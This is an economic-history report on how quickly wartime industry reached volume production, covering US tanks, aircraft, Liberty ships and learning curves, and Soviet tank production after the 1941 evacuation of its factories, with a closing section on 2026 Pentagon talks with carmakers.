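| August 1940 | The government creates the Defense Plant Corporation to finance factories |
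| September 1940 | Work begins on the Detroit Tank Arsenal |
| May 1941 | The Defense Plant Corporation places its first large order for machine tools |
| August 1941 | The government begins to limit car production |
| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor |

An educational order was a small contract, awarded without bidding, that paid a company to study a weapon, suggest changes to make it easier to produce, and test its production methods. The gun maker Winchester estimated that one such order let it start full production of the M1 rifle a year sooner. These orders taught companies how to make weapons but did not give them the plant to make many. The Army also neglected some important products, placing only two educational orders for tanks, neither of which helped much.

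Foreign orders were much larger. Britain took over France's contracts when France fell, and British purchases reached $2.7 billion by the end of 1940. These orders gave manufacturers a reason to expand before American demand arrived, but they also sent abroad weapons that American forces lacked. In June 1940 the US Army Air Corps had about a tenth as many planes as Germany, according to Harrison's *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank.

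Companies were afraid to build weapons plants because a firm that borrowed to build one could lose everything if the orders stopped. The Defense Plant Corporation therefore paid for plants and equipment, kept ownership, and leased them to companies to run for a fee. Through the War Department it financed $1.53 billion of facilities, half of which went to plants for carmakers. This was at-risk production on a large scale, because the United States might have stayed out of the war. Hacker writes that most of the new munitions plants were running before the country entered.

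Aircraft purchases and tank output both peaked in 1943, at most about two years after Pearl Harbor but about three years or more after Roosevelt's call for 50,000 aircraft.

### Machine tools

Machine tools cut and shape metal parts, and nearly every weapons factory needed them at the same time. In 1940 about 200 firms, averaging fewer than 100 employees each, made most of the country's supply. Many of these firms refused to expand because they remembered how quickly orders could vanish. Customers waited six to twelve months for delivery.

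Contractors lengthened the wait for tools by usually ordering them only after signing the main contract, when they already needed them. Some companies also hoarded idle tools. The Defense Plant Corporation responded by ordering tools in advance for a pool that contractors could draw on. It spent $235 million on its first large order in May 1941 and $1.36 billion in 1942. The pool shortened the critical path because factories could get tools from stock instead of waiting for small firms to make them.

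Government money could not entirely remove the shortage of machine tools. Ford had to design 8,128 new ones to make aircraft engines. Chrysler needed more than 7,000 for its engine plant in Chicago and still had only three-quarters of them in late 1943.

### Stopping the production of cars

Carmakers employed about half a million people and knew more about mass production than anyone else. In 1940 they used more steel, rubber, nickel and lead than any other civilian industry. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, ran the government's production office, but he had little power to make companies accept defense work. Car sales were recovering from the Depression, and carmakers saw no reason to give up profitable cars for risky military contracts.

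In April 1941 Knudsen persuaded automakers to cut output by about 20 percent starting in August. The cut was measured against a record year, so they gave up little. A rival agency then announced a 50 percent cut without consulting Knudsen's staff, and after an argument the government settled on a compulsory cut of 43 percent. Officials feared that a deeper cut would put people out of work before defense jobs were ready for them.

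The attack on Pearl Harbor ended the argument over converting car factories to defense work. In January 1942 the new War Production Board, at its first meeting, ordered companies to stop making cars once they had met that month's quotas. The industry's defense work grew by 46 percent in two months, and by July about 95 percent of the industry was working on defense.

The time lost to the delay depends on whether car plants could have made weapons. Early estimates of the share that companies could convert ranged from 15 to 50 percent, and the industry's own figures were at the low end. Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, later testified that the companies had supplied inaccurate data. A Senate committee noted that the companies changed their minds about what they could convert only after the government stopped car production. Wanek finds no direct evidence that the companies misled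 anyone on purpose.

The companies' objections were reasonable for some products. Car plants lacked the reinforced floors, layout and tooling needed to build tanks. In October 1941 carmakers planned to do 62 percent of their defense work in new government plants and 38 percent in converted ones. But officials made that choice while car lines were still running, so it partly reflects a lack of free space. Stopping car production in 1940 would probably have sped up the production of trucks and parts much more than that of finished tanks or aircraft. It would also have saved materials. Carmakers had used 18 percent of the nation's steel in 1939, and shortages of steel alloys delayed weapons production well into 1942.

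### Trucks and jeeps, tanks, and synthetic rubber

Three wartime products show how much the time to reach volume production depended on what a factory had made before. The dates in the table are approximate, and "volume" means output near the program's planned scale.

| Product | Plants | Large order | Volume | Time | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeeps | Mostly converted car plants | July 1941 | First half of 1942 | Under a year | Choosing a design; special axles |
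| Tanks | Locomotive works and new government plants | Mid-1940 | Early 1942 | About 18 months | Tooling, design changes, alloy steel |
| Synthetic rubber | New government plants | Early 1942 | Early 1944 | About two years | Raw chemicals, equipment, disputes over the process |

Trucks and jeeps were the military products closest to what carmakers already made. Military truck output rose from about 180,000 in 1941 to about 620,000 in 1942. A rule requiring the Army to accept the lowest bid had slowed it down, because several companies made different models with different parts. In 1940 the War Department dropped the rule and began negotiating with chosen companies, which let the Army buy fewer types.

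The jeep was a new design that used many existing parts, though its four-wheel drive needed axles and joints that few firms made. The Army asked for bids in July 1940, and American Bantam, a small car company, delivered a prototype in about seven weeks. The Army then spent most of a year testing and comparing versions from three companies. It placed a large order with Willys-Overland in July 1941, and Ford joined as a second producer that autumn. The jeep reached volume production between one and a half and two years after the request for bids, and more than half of that time went to choosing a design.

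Tank production required more new plant. From 1920 to 1935 the Army had built only 35 tanks, by hand and to different designs. It turned first to locomotive makers, who had experience with heavy steel but were used to building a few machines at a time. Knudsen asked Chrysler to apply mass production instead. The government paid for the Detroit Tank Arsenal, which Chrysler began in September 1940 and finished in April 1941. The plant needed 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures, and reached full operation early in 1942.

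Chrysler had barely started making the M3 tank when the Army replaced it with the M4 Sherman. The Army's tank program had lower priority than ships and aircraft for tools and materials, and Chrysler's president, K. T. Keller, recalled that its priorities "melted away like snow on a hot day". In November 1942 a shortage of steel tracks left more than 10,000 tanks unfinished.

Tank output still reached 24,997 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943. Nobody in 1940 could have known how many tanks the Army would need, and by 1943 the country had too much capacity. Its 16 tank plants could make 7,705 tanks a month, but production peaked at about 4,000 a month because the Army had cut its requirements. Officials closed four of the plants by the end of that year.

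The United States had no plants it could convert to making synthetic rubber. Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut off about 90 percent of the country's natural rubber supply. American companies knew how to make a substitute from two chemicals, butadiene and styrene, by a method developed in Germany, but the country had made only about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber of all kinds in 1941. The government had ordered a few small plants that year and greatly enlarged the program after Pearl Harbor. It eventually spent about $700 million on some 50 plants, which private companies ran.

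The supply of butadiene limited synthetic rubber production. Officials argued for months over whether to make it from petroleum or from grain alcohol, and the petroleum route competed with aviation gasoline for refinery equipment. In September 1942 a committee of the financier Bernard Baruch, the Harvard president James Conant and the MIT president Karl Compton urged the government to push ahead with the plants under way instead of redesigning the program. Officials kept both routes, and the alcohol plants, which started sooner, made most of the butadiene in 1943 while the petroleum plants caught up. Meanwhile the country relied on its rubber stockpile, reclaimed rubber, and gasoline rationing, which saved tires by reducing driving.

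Synthetic rubber output rose to about 22,000 tons in 1942, 230,000 in 1943 and 760,000 in 1944. The 1944 output was more than all the rubber the country had used in 1940. The program took about two years, most of it spent on construction and start-up. The Manhattan Project's gaseous diffusion plant took roughly as long.

Across the three products, resemblance to an existing product seems to have saved more time than idle factory capacity did. Manufacturers delivered jeeps quickly even though car factories were busy when the Army ordered them. The thousands of idle workers in Detroit in 1939 would not have made tanks any sooner without a design, a factory and tools.

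### Aircraft plants with no slack left

Aircraft were the largest item in the military budget, and their makers had little idle capacity. In May 1940 most people thought Roosevelt's goal of 50,000 planes was nearly impossible, and two leading economists, Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, calculated that the country lacked the capacity to meet it. In 1944 alone the industry made about 100,000 planes.

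Ilzetzki studied how aircraft plants increased production, using the monthly reports they had to send to the Army Air Forces. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, and give the worker-hours spent on the last plane delivered each month, the floor space in use, and the hours worked on each shift. After January 1942, hours and floor space each grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft grew about 3.5-fold. More labor and floor space therefore explain most of the growth in numbers, and higher productivity explains the rest. Productivity explains a good deal more of the growth if output is measured by weight, because later aircraft were much heavier.

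It is hard to tell whether large orders caused the gains in productivity, because officials sent orders to the plants they expected to deliver. A productive plant would get more orders even if filling them did not make it more productive. Ilzetzki found that the production lines that accumulated the most output had already been more productive in the preceding year, which also casts doubt on simple estimates of learning curves.

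Ilzetzki needed changes in demand unrelated to how well a particular plant was run. For each production line, he used the output that month of all other US lines making the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers, fighters or transports. Military strategy largely set the balance between these types. For example, when commanders learned in 1943 that bombers needed fighter escorts, demand rose for fighters from efficient and inefficient plants alike. He then compared lines whose demand rose with lines whose demand did not, allowing for lasting differences between lines and for changes that affected all lines in a given month.

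Within a year, output per worker-hour rose by about a third of a percent for each extra percent of demand. Total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and floor space) rose by a similar amount. A plant whose orders rose by 30 percent would produce about 10 percent more per hour a year later, so it would need only about 18 percent more hours to fill those orders.

Productivity gains were larger in plants that were already heavily used. Ilzetzki measured use as the hours a plant worked divided by the hours it would work if it ran its busiest shift around the clock. Plants normally ran at about 35 percent, or 60 hours a week, and the median rose to 52 percent by the end of 1942. Among plants that began with above-median use, extra demand raised output per hour by about 60 percent more than in the others, and total factor productivity by about twice as much.

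Managers in stretched plants had more to gain from changing how they worked. Aircraft makers had built planes almost by hand to each customer's order, but during the war they moved to standardized models, interchangeable parts and assembly lines. Stretched plants outsourced about 10 percent of their production hours within six months of a rise in demand, and they limited absenteeism better than other plants. In 1943, output rose steeply even though plants ran for a smaller share of the day, so longer operating hours cannot explain the increase.

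These results weaken the idle-capacity account, since output grew fastest after the slack had gone. But they don't show that any busy factory can do the same. Even the less stretched plants in the sample were busier than usual, so Ilzetzki had no idle plants for comparison. Aircraft makers also had a lot of room to improve, because they could adopt methods that carmakers had already worked out. A modern plant that already uses the best methods would have less to gain. And the government paid for much of the new floor space, which Ilzetzki found became usable about nine months after the spending.

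More workers and floor space could not make up for the time that design changes took. Ford had to make 372 changes to the B-24 bomber's initial design, which took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. The company learned to build the old version in fixed batches while it prepared the line for the new one, so that changes interrupted production less often.

### Whether the war made factories more efficient

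In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), the economic historian Alexander Field disputes the view that wartime pressure made American industry more productive. He estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell during the war and was still lower in 1948 than in 1941. Companies switched from familiar products to unfamiliar ones. Shortages of rubber, steel and other materials held up production, and firms hoarded supplies in case they ran out. Workers got much better at building bombers, but that skill was of little use once the country went back to making cars and refrigerators.

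Robert Gordon had argued the opposite in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He held that the pressure of wartime orders taught companies better methods, which they kept, and that government-funded plants and machines remained useful. His main evidence is that output per hour did not fall back after the war. Field replies that much of the progress Gordon credits to the war came earlier, in the 1930s.

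Wartime figures for manufacturing as a whole are hard to interpret, because combining tanks and trucks into one total requires prices, and the government set weapons prices by contract. Field's comparison of 1941 with 1948 largely avoids this problem, since industry made mostly civilian goods in both years. His case against a lasting gain is therefore stronger than his estimate for the war years.

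Field and Ilzetzki can both be right. Ilzetzki compared aircraft plants with one another, so any loss that hit all of them equally, such as a material shortage, does not show up in his estimates. He also studied an industry that grew enormously and kept making one kind of product. Field's totals include factories that had to change products twice, in 1942 and again in 1945. Field's argument matters more for the resources used than for speed, since the weapons arrived in great numbers but took more labor and machinery than a gradual buildup would have needed.

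### The reserve in 2026

US military officials have again sought help from carmakers, holding early talks with General Motors, Ford and other companies about whether they could shift quickly to defense work, according to Reuters' *Pentagon approaches automakers, manufacturers to boost weapons production, WSJ reports* (2026). The talks began before the war with Iran, which has since depleted American munitions.

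In June 2026 General Motors' defense subsidiary agreed to work with Lockheed Martin, which makes interceptors for the Patriot air-defense system (Secard, 2026, *Lockheed Martin and GM Defense to collaborate on manufacturing*). By September Lockheed had its first batch of components, after a turnaround of 22 days (Stone, 2026, *Lockheed Martin gets first batch of Patriot interceptor parts from General Motors*). That is fast, but a first batch is still far from volume production, as was the jeep prototype, which took only about seven weeks.

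The Pentagon's talks with carmakers in November covered motors, engines and sensors for drones. General Motors was considering a drone motor about the size of a riding lawn mower's, according to Prokerala's *Pentagon eyes automakers for drone parts*. The companies had signed nothing, and profit margins were an obstacle (Betz, 2026, *Pentagon reportedly in talks with GM, Ford to scale US military drone production*). Carmakers had raised a similar objection about profit margins in 1940.

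These products fit the wartime pattern because a motor or a machined part, unlike a complete missile, is close to what a car plant already makes. Harrison writes that modern production lines have little excess capacity and that weapons depend on global supply chains and more complex technology. A carmaker can retool its own plant, but it cannot easily retool hundreds of suppliers, some of them abroad. Companies also have to prove that their parts meet military standards before anyone can use them.

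In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee's defense panel proposed $131 million for a reserve network of commercial plants that could switch to military work in a crisis. Wanek supports the idea but thinks the sum is far too small. The Defense Plant Corporation's wartime spending on plants for carmakers was nearly six times as large, even before adjusting for inflation. The corporation also bought buildings and tools for the companies to run, whereas a reserve network would mostly pay companies to be ready. Certifying suppliers and testing production methods in advance would serve the same purpose as the old educational orders, which saved Winchester a year on a rifle but could not make up for missing plants.

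## Liberty ships and learning by repetition

The Liberty ship was adapted from an existing British cargo steamer, so its history shows how fast a country can raise output of a known product but not how fast engineers can develop a new one. American yards built 2,710 of them between 1941 and 1945 (Bourneuf 1990, *Workhorse of the Fleet*), and the fall in the time and labor each ship took is the standard example of learning by repetition.

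### Choosing a proven design

By early 1940 Germany was sinking British merchant ships faster than British yards could replace them. That autumn Britain sent a mission to North America to order 60 plain steamers, each able to carry about 10,000 tons at 11 knots. On January 3, 1941, President Roosevelt announced that the United States would build 200 emergency cargo ships of its own.

The US Maritime Commission, the federal agency in charge of merchant shipbuilding, drew up an American alternative within days. Its hull had mostly straight lines, so yards would have had to heat and bend fewer steel plates. Shipbuilders thought it would be easier to build, but Admiral Vickery, the commission's vice chairman, chose the British design. He judged that bending more frames would add only slightly to the work, and nobody had tested the new hull at sea. The naval architects Gibbs & Cox had also begun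 redrawing the British plans for American yards.

The Liberty ship used an old type of steam engine. Turbines were impossible to get, but machine shops across the country could make the older engine, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *SS Patrick Henry*. Many ship's engineers already knew how to run it, which shortened training.

The country did not have enough building ways, the sloping berths on which workers assemble a hull, so the commission hired seven new yards. It signed the first contract on March 14, 1941, and workers laid the first keel 47 days later, when the yard was almost certainly unfinished. They launched that ship, the *Patrick Henry*, in September and delivered it on December 30. That was 244 days after they laid the keel and almost a year after Roosevelt's announcement.

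### Faster building in more yards

Bourneuf's monthly figures count the days from keel laying to delivery. They leave out 86 ships that yards built as tankers or coal carriers.

| Month | Yards delivering ships | Ships delivered | Average days to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 2 | 2 | 236 |
| June 1942 | 9 | 51 | 122 |
| December 1942 | 12 | 82 | 55 |
| May 1943 | 15 | 120 | 58 |
| December 1943 | 12 | 118 | 42 |
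| August 1944 | 9 | 50 | 62 |
| December 1944 | 8 | 44 | 49 |

Liberty ships took an average of about 51 days to build in 1943. Shorter building times raised output because a yard that halves each hull's time on the berth can launch twice as many ships from the same berths. The Oregon Shipbuilding yard delivered 197 ships from 11 berths in 1943, or one from each berth about every 20 days.

Yards saved this time mainly by prefabrication. Workers welded large sections of the next ship in shops and on nearby platforms while another hull still occupied the slipway, and cranes later lifted the sections into place. The stages of building a ship could therefore overlap, much as development and plant construction did in crash programs.

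The best-known result was the *Robert E. Peary*, which a yard in Richmond, California, launched in November 1942, 4 days, 15 hours and 26 minutes after laying the keel. The record was good publicity, but it understated the work involved. Before the keel was laid, workers had already done 152,000 feet of welding, almost three-quarters of the total, and combined about 250,000 parts into 97 units. They then lifted one unit into place every 69 minutes. The average Liberty ship delivered that month had taken 56 days. Building times for ordinary Liberty ships also leave out any work done before the keel was laid, though this distorts them less, so building time probably fell by more than the labor each ship required.

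The yards had delivered the original 200 ships by July 1942, 18 months after Roosevelt's announcement and ahead of the end-of-year target. By then the country was at war and needed far more ships. A better date for mass deployment is March 1943, 26 months after the announcement, when deliveries first passed 100 a month.

Building times rose again in 1944, although the yards had more experience than ever. This was partly because Pacific Coast yards, the fastest on average, built only 22 percent of the ships delivered that year, down from 53 percent in 1943, as several of them finished their Liberty contracts and moved on to other ships.

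### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later headed US aircraft production during the war, proposed a rule for the cost of making a given aircraft in a given plant. Each time the plant's cumulative output doubles, the cost per aircraft falls by the same percentage. This learning curve, or Wright's law, is written

c(x) = c(1) · x^(−b)

where c(1) is the cost of the first unit, c(x) is the cost of unit number x, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). With b = 0.322, the learning rate is 20 percent.

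If the first ship takes a million worker-hours and the learning rate is 20 percent, the second takes 800,000, the fourth 640,000, the eighth 512,000 and the hundredth about 227,000. Most of the gain comes early. Hours per ship fall to half the original by the ninth ship and a quarter by about the 74th, but they don't reach an eighth until about the 640th. At ten ships a month, going from a quarter to an eighth would take almost five years.

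### Capital and haste in the shipyards

In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping credited the large fall in worker-hours per Liberty ship to learning from production experience. But the yards also added equipment as they gained experience, so a calculation that leaves out the equipment overstates the effect of repetition.

Suppose hours per ship fall by 60 percent while cumulative output doubles four times. The apparent learning rate is about 20 percent per doubling. If new cranes and welding machines alone would have cut hours by 30 percent, repetition explains only the rest of the decline, and the learning rate falls to about 13 percent.

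University of Houston economist Peter Thompson used National Archives records to measure the yards' capital investment. In a draft titled *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) linked the rise in output per worker at the large Calship yard in Los Angeles to more capital per worker and lower quality, leaving almost nothing for learning to explain. In the journal article of the same title, Thompson (2001) reported more cautiously that including the capital data changes estimates of the learning rate, and that yards achieved part of the gain at the expense of quality. The article is the safer guide because the draft's stronger claim rested on a single yard.

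Whether equipment or repetition made the shipyards faster matters to a government in a hurry. It can buy cranes and welding machines at the start of a program, although they still have to arrive. If repetition is responsible, a yard has to build its early ships slowly before it can build later ones quickly.

Walsh-Kaiser, in Rhode Island, averaged 209 days per ship over 11 Liberty ships, while the Richmond yard that built the *Peary* averaged 41 days over 351. Experience explains some of that gap, but management may explain more. A 1945 study by Allan Searle found that rates of improvement differed more between yards than between types of ship within one yard. Officials may also have sent more orders to good yards, a problem Ilzetzki had to allow for in his study of aircraft plants.

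Wartime shipyards seem to have retained what they learned. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found that the rate of forgetting was much lower than earlier researchers had estimated, and possibly zero.

### Cracked hulls

Thompson's 1997 draft measured quality by the chance that a ship developed fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. In 1944 the Secretary of the Navy set up a board to investigate such fractures. Of 2,993 welded merchant ships, most of them Liberties, 432 had cracked. Most of the cracks were minor, but in 95 ships they reached the main structure of the hull, and five ships broke in two.

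The board blamed a combination of causes. Square hatch corners concentrated stress, which riveted ships could tolerate but welded ones could not. The steel became brittle in the cold. Welders did poor work or joined the plates in the wrong order, which left stress locked into the hull. Heavy loads and rough, cold seas also contributed. The remedies included rounded, reinforced hatch corners and riveted seams to stop cracks from spreading.

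Among the causes of the hull fractures, only the poor welding clearly came from haste. The problems with the steel and the hatch corners arose because the yards moved to welded hulls before engineers understood how they would behave. But welding also made prefabrication fast, so the yards could not easily have avoided the risk without losing speed. Five ships broke in two, a small loss compared with the more than 215 merchant ships that the Germans sank in the last four months of 1939 alone.

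Rushed work also saved the yards some time that ships later lost at sea. Engineers traced many worn main bearings to engines that the yards had installed out of alignment. Bourneuf writes that the yards prioritized delivery times over avoiding later repair delays.

### Separating experience from time

Costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to a product's own output, such as better methods borrowed from other industries. In most industries these effects are hard to separate from learning. Suppose cumulative output grows by 10 percent a year and cost falls by 7 percent a year. Wright's law with b of about 0.76 fits those figures, but so does a constant 7 percent annual decline with no learning. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested both rules on 51 products and found that they usually forecast costs about equally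 well, because output of many products grows at a steady rate.

Falling costs can also raise cumulative output, because lower prices attract buyers. A researcher who ignores this may overestimate how much costs will fall if a government simply orders more.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used US military production in the Second World War to get around both problems. Battlefield needs largely determined how much the government ordered. In March 1942 the War Production Board listed speed of delivery first among its rules for placing contracts and left out price. Orders rose steeply, leveled off and then fell, so cumulative output did not grow at a steady rate. Ford's production of M-20 armored cars peaked in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the hours needed per car kept falling.

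The researchers estimated the equation

c = c₀ · Z^(−b) · e^(−at)

where c is unit cost, c₀ is a constant, Z is cumulative output, t is time in months, and a is the monthly rate at which cost falls regardless of output. They applied it to three sets of data.

| Data | b | Learning rate | Time trend per month | Share of the cost fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker-hours per unit for 152 aircraft, ship and vehicle series | 0.217 | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
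| Early and late unit costs of 523 military products | 0.055 | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Indexes of War Department contract prices | 0.106 | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

With time left out, the first data set gave a learning rate of about 20 percent, the figure usually associated with Wright's law. Some of that apparent learning was due to the passage of time. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

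The results for worker-hours are the most reliable. In the contract price data, the effect of experience disappears if each branch of the War Department has its own time trend, though that estimate is imprecise. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate each product's prewar output. Under a wide range of assumptions, the time trend never accounted for more than about 70 percent of the fall in cost.

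Their measure of experience covers anything that grows with a product's output, including research and possibly new machinery, so their estimates don't conflict with Thompson's finding about capital. The estimates support the view that large orders lower costs, whether because workers learn by repetition or because companies buy better equipment. But they leave out much of the cost of switching factories to new products, which Field partly blames for the wartime fall in manufacturing productivity.

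### What larger orders can speed up

By increasing orders, a government can speed up the productivity gains that come from experience, but not those that come with time. If a program's cumulative output grows to 16 times its starting level in a year, the estimates in the table's first row imply that experience cuts worker-hours per unit by 45 percent and the time trend cuts them by 23 percent, for a combined fall of 58 percent.

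If the government wanted the same fall in six months, the time trend would cut hours by only 12 percent, so more of the fall would have to come from experience. Cumulative output would have to reach 29 times its starting level in half the time, requiring almost four times the monthly rate of production. Factories, tools and workers would have to be ready for that rate before hours fell.

Adding plants to reach that rate weakens the learning effect if each plant has to learn for itself. Studies of the wartime shipyards disagree about how much yards learned from one another. Some found only mild effects, and others found larger ones that depended on how researchers measured experience. Ten new yards that build ten ships each may therefore gain less from repetition than one yard that builds a hundred.

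Larger orders also lower unit costs least for goods that industry already makes in bulk, because their cumulative output takes a long time to double. Contract prices for the Army's Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods, rose during the war while prices for the other branches fell.

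## Soviet factory evacuation and tank production, 1941 to 1943

The Soviet Union had to move much of its arms industry out of the German army's path before it could raise output. Its main tank, the T-34, was already in production when Germany invaded on June 22, 1941, so this section measures time from the invasion. The case gives a rough estimate of how long a country needs to restart production of an existing design in a new location.

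### The move east

On the second day of the war, Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank works in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals, an industrial region roughly 900 miles east of Moscow. On the third day, he ordered the country's main armor rolling mill moved out of Mariupol, in southern Ukraine, and set up a committee to run the evacuation. These dates come from Mark Harrison's *Industry and the Economy* (2008). A few senior officials then made most of the decisions, often without reference to any formal plan.

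The Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 enterprises by the end of 1941, nearly half of them to the Urals. The move took about a million railway wagons, and the enterprises may have held as much as an eighth of Soviet industry's assets. Between 17 and 25 million civilians also moved, according to *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History).

The railways carried troops west and factories east at the same time. Troops had priority, so evacuation trains sometimes waited on sidings for days. Some arrived at places that had made no preparations. Managers had to keep plants producing as long as possible without leaving it too late to move them. Soviet forces destroyed much of what they could not move.

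Many plants also lost their suppliers. The Kirov works had bought parts from firms around Leningrad, but the Urals had no factories making bearings, rubber parts or vehicle electrics, as Melnikov (2021) notes in *Диспропорции между развитием гражданской промышленности и военпрома*, a paper on the imbalance between civilian and military industry.

### From Kharkov to Nizhny Tagil

Plant 183 in Kharkov, eastern Ukraine, designed the T-34 and was its largest producer. According to History of War's *T-34 Medium Tank Production*, it built 553 in the first half of 1941 and another 939, about 260 a month, between July and its evacuation. On September 13 the government ordered it to move to Nizhny Tagil, more than 1,000 miles away. The first of 43 trains left four days later and the last on October 19. Most of the equipment arrived, but only 10 percent of the workers and 20 percent of the engineers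 came with it.

The Kharkov plant moved into a nearly complete railway-car factory with large empty halls. Parts of the buildings still had no roof, and temperatures fell to −40°C. Women and children who had never built tanks did much of the work. The plant finished its first 25 T-34s in December, about three months after the order to move and about seven weeks after the last train left. The trains had also carried part-finished tank components, according to Мемориал Победа 79's *Tagilskie tanki*, so much of the work on the first tanks was probably done in Kharkov.

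Planners wanted 430 tanks from the evacuated Kharkov plant in January 1942 (Tank Archives, *Order of the People's Commissariat of Defense #80-Mss*, 2019), well above what it had managed in Kharkov with its full workforce. The number of T-34s reaching the front did not jump until May (Tank Archives, *Table of arrivals of tanks at the front lines in 1941*, 2022). Allowing about a month between factory and front, the plant probably regained its Kharkov rate in March or April, six or seven months after the evacuation order. At 260 tanks a month, five months of lost output would have been about 1,300 tanks, and the plant's early production in the Urals made up only part of that.

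### Chelyabinsk and Gorky

The tractor plant at Chelyabinsk, also in the Urals, started from a better position. In June 1940 the government had decided that it should build the KV, a heavy tank designed at the Kirov works, and the plant was already preparing to do so when the Kirov works' equipment and about 3,000 of its workers arrived in 1941. On October 6 the government renamed the Chelyabinsk plant the Kirov plant, according to Libmonster, and it became the center of a group of factories making heavy tanks.

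Vasily Emelyanov, a defense industry manager, later described how workers installed a heavy press for making turret parts. In peacetime the job would have taken four to six months. Managers brought in camp beds and food so that work never stopped, and the press was running within two weeks. His memoir comes from a Soviet collection celebrating the home front, so it probably describes one of the best cases.

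The Krasnoye Sormovo shipyard in Gorky, east of Moscow, did not have to move, but it had never made a T-34. On July 1, 1941, the government ordered it to start making them and planned for 710 by the end of the year. It built 161, according to *Надо раздувать дело … вовсю*, an archival study of the tank industry in the first months of the war. Engineers had to redo most of the drawings to suit the yard's equipment. Officials promised 405 machine tools and delivered 219. Because one large lathe never came, trucks carried turret rings to Moscow and back for machining. The government dismissed the director and put him on trial. The yard first reached 250 tanks a month in July 1942, a year after the order.

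### Output

The 1941 figures for all types come from the monthly averages in Harrison's *Barbarossa* (1992), and the annual totals come from Harrison's *The volume of Soviet munitions output, 1937-1944* (1989). The 1942 and 1943 rows are half of the annual totals, so they don't show changes within each year.

| Half-year | Tanks and self-propelled guns, all types | T-34s |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 1941 | About 1,800 | About 900 |
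| Second half of 1941 | About 4,800 | About 2,100 |
| 1942, average of both halves | About 12,200 | About 6,300 |
| 1943, average of both halves | About 12,000 | Probably more than 7,500 |

Harrison's table has no separate count of T-34s for 1943 and uses the 1942 share instead, which gives about 6,200 per half-year. That looks too low, because History of War's factory totals imply that plants built nearly 20,000 of the original model between the start of 1943 and its last months of production in 1944.

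Total tank output rose in late 1941 even as factories were being evacuated, partly because the Stalingrad plant built 1,000 T-34s after the invasion and partly because car and machinery plants began making the T-60, a simple light tank with a modified car engine. The government had ordered 10,000 light tanks by the end of the year and received 1,830. The effect of the evacuation is visible in the supply of the heavier T-34s and KVs, which fell from 540 a month in the third quarter to 400 in the fourth, during the battle of Moscow.

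Harrison reports in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (2000) that Soviet war production of all kinds was within 5 percent of its wartime peak by the last quarter of 1942, about 18 months after the invasion. German output did not near its peak until mid-1944, about 18 months later.

### Why it went fast

The T-34 had gone through its worst production problems before the war. In 1940 the government asked for 700 and got 183. By the summer of 1941 engineers had working drawings, tooling and a plant with trained workers, which could send sample parts to new producers. The tank kept the gearbox, steering and suspension of an older Soviet design. Soviet factories had made nearly 30,000 tanks in the 1930s. Many were useless by 1941, but Harrison argues that factories learned to mass-produce weapons with interchangeable parts by making them.

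The Urals sites supplied buildings, power and heavy machinery, but not tank production lines. Soviet leaders had hoped since 1929 that tractor plants could switch to tanks, but Melnikov finds that those plants failed to start tank production in the 1930s, and that Chelyabinsk made very little use of tractor methods once it became a tank plant.

Engineers also made the tank easier to build. They simplified 770 parts and eliminated more than 5,600 between 1941 and 1943, according to Weapons and Warfare. At Gorky, the time needed to make the parts for one hull fell from 200 hours before the war to 36 in December 1941. The hours of work per tank also fell. Plant 183's price for a T-34 fell from 251,900 rubles in 1941 to 136,600 in 1943, according to Tank Archives' *T-34 Prices* (2018). Costs fell less than prices, because officials found in 1942 that arms makers had been charging far more than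 their costs, and forced prices down.

Long production runs helped the Soviet Union outproduce Germany with a weaker industrial base. The Red Army accepted a few rugged models and rarely changed them, while the German army kept asking for improvements and special versions. In January 1944 Germany had 18 types of tank and armored vehicle in production and the Soviet Union had six. Harrison considers long runs the main reason for the Soviet lead. He reaches this conclusion by ruling out larger resources and better prewar plans, and he calls the direct evidence imperfect.

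Under threat of punishment, workers increased their average industrial week from 48 hours to 54 or 55. At Chelyabinsk, managers cancelled leave, the working day ran to as much as 11 hours, and anyone who left the job risked a labor camp, according to Museum Berlin-Karlshorst's *Montage von Panzergeschützen im Traktorenwerk Tscheljabinsk, 1943*. Prisoners were a small part of the arms workforce, at 68,000 of the 853,000 workers sent to defense plants in 1942, though many more worked in mining, logging and construction. Longer hours explain less of the increase in output per worker than better methods do. In engineering and metalworking, output per worker in 1942 was about 2.5 times the 1940 level and output per hour was about 1.8 times, so hours per worker rose by only about a third.

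### What it cost

Factories delivered many tanks incomplete or badly made in the first half of the war. Diesel engines were scarce, so only five of the 161 tanks Gorky built in 1941 had the diesel the design called for. The rest used a gasoline aircraft engine. The Stalingrad factory ran short of rubber and fitted steel wheels.

Poor quality mattered less than it would have in peacetime, because the average Soviet tank lasted little more than three months and did not need an engine built to last for years. In the worst weeks of the winter of 1941, front-line forces lost a tenth of their armored vehicles every week. Much of the new output therefore only replaced recent losses.

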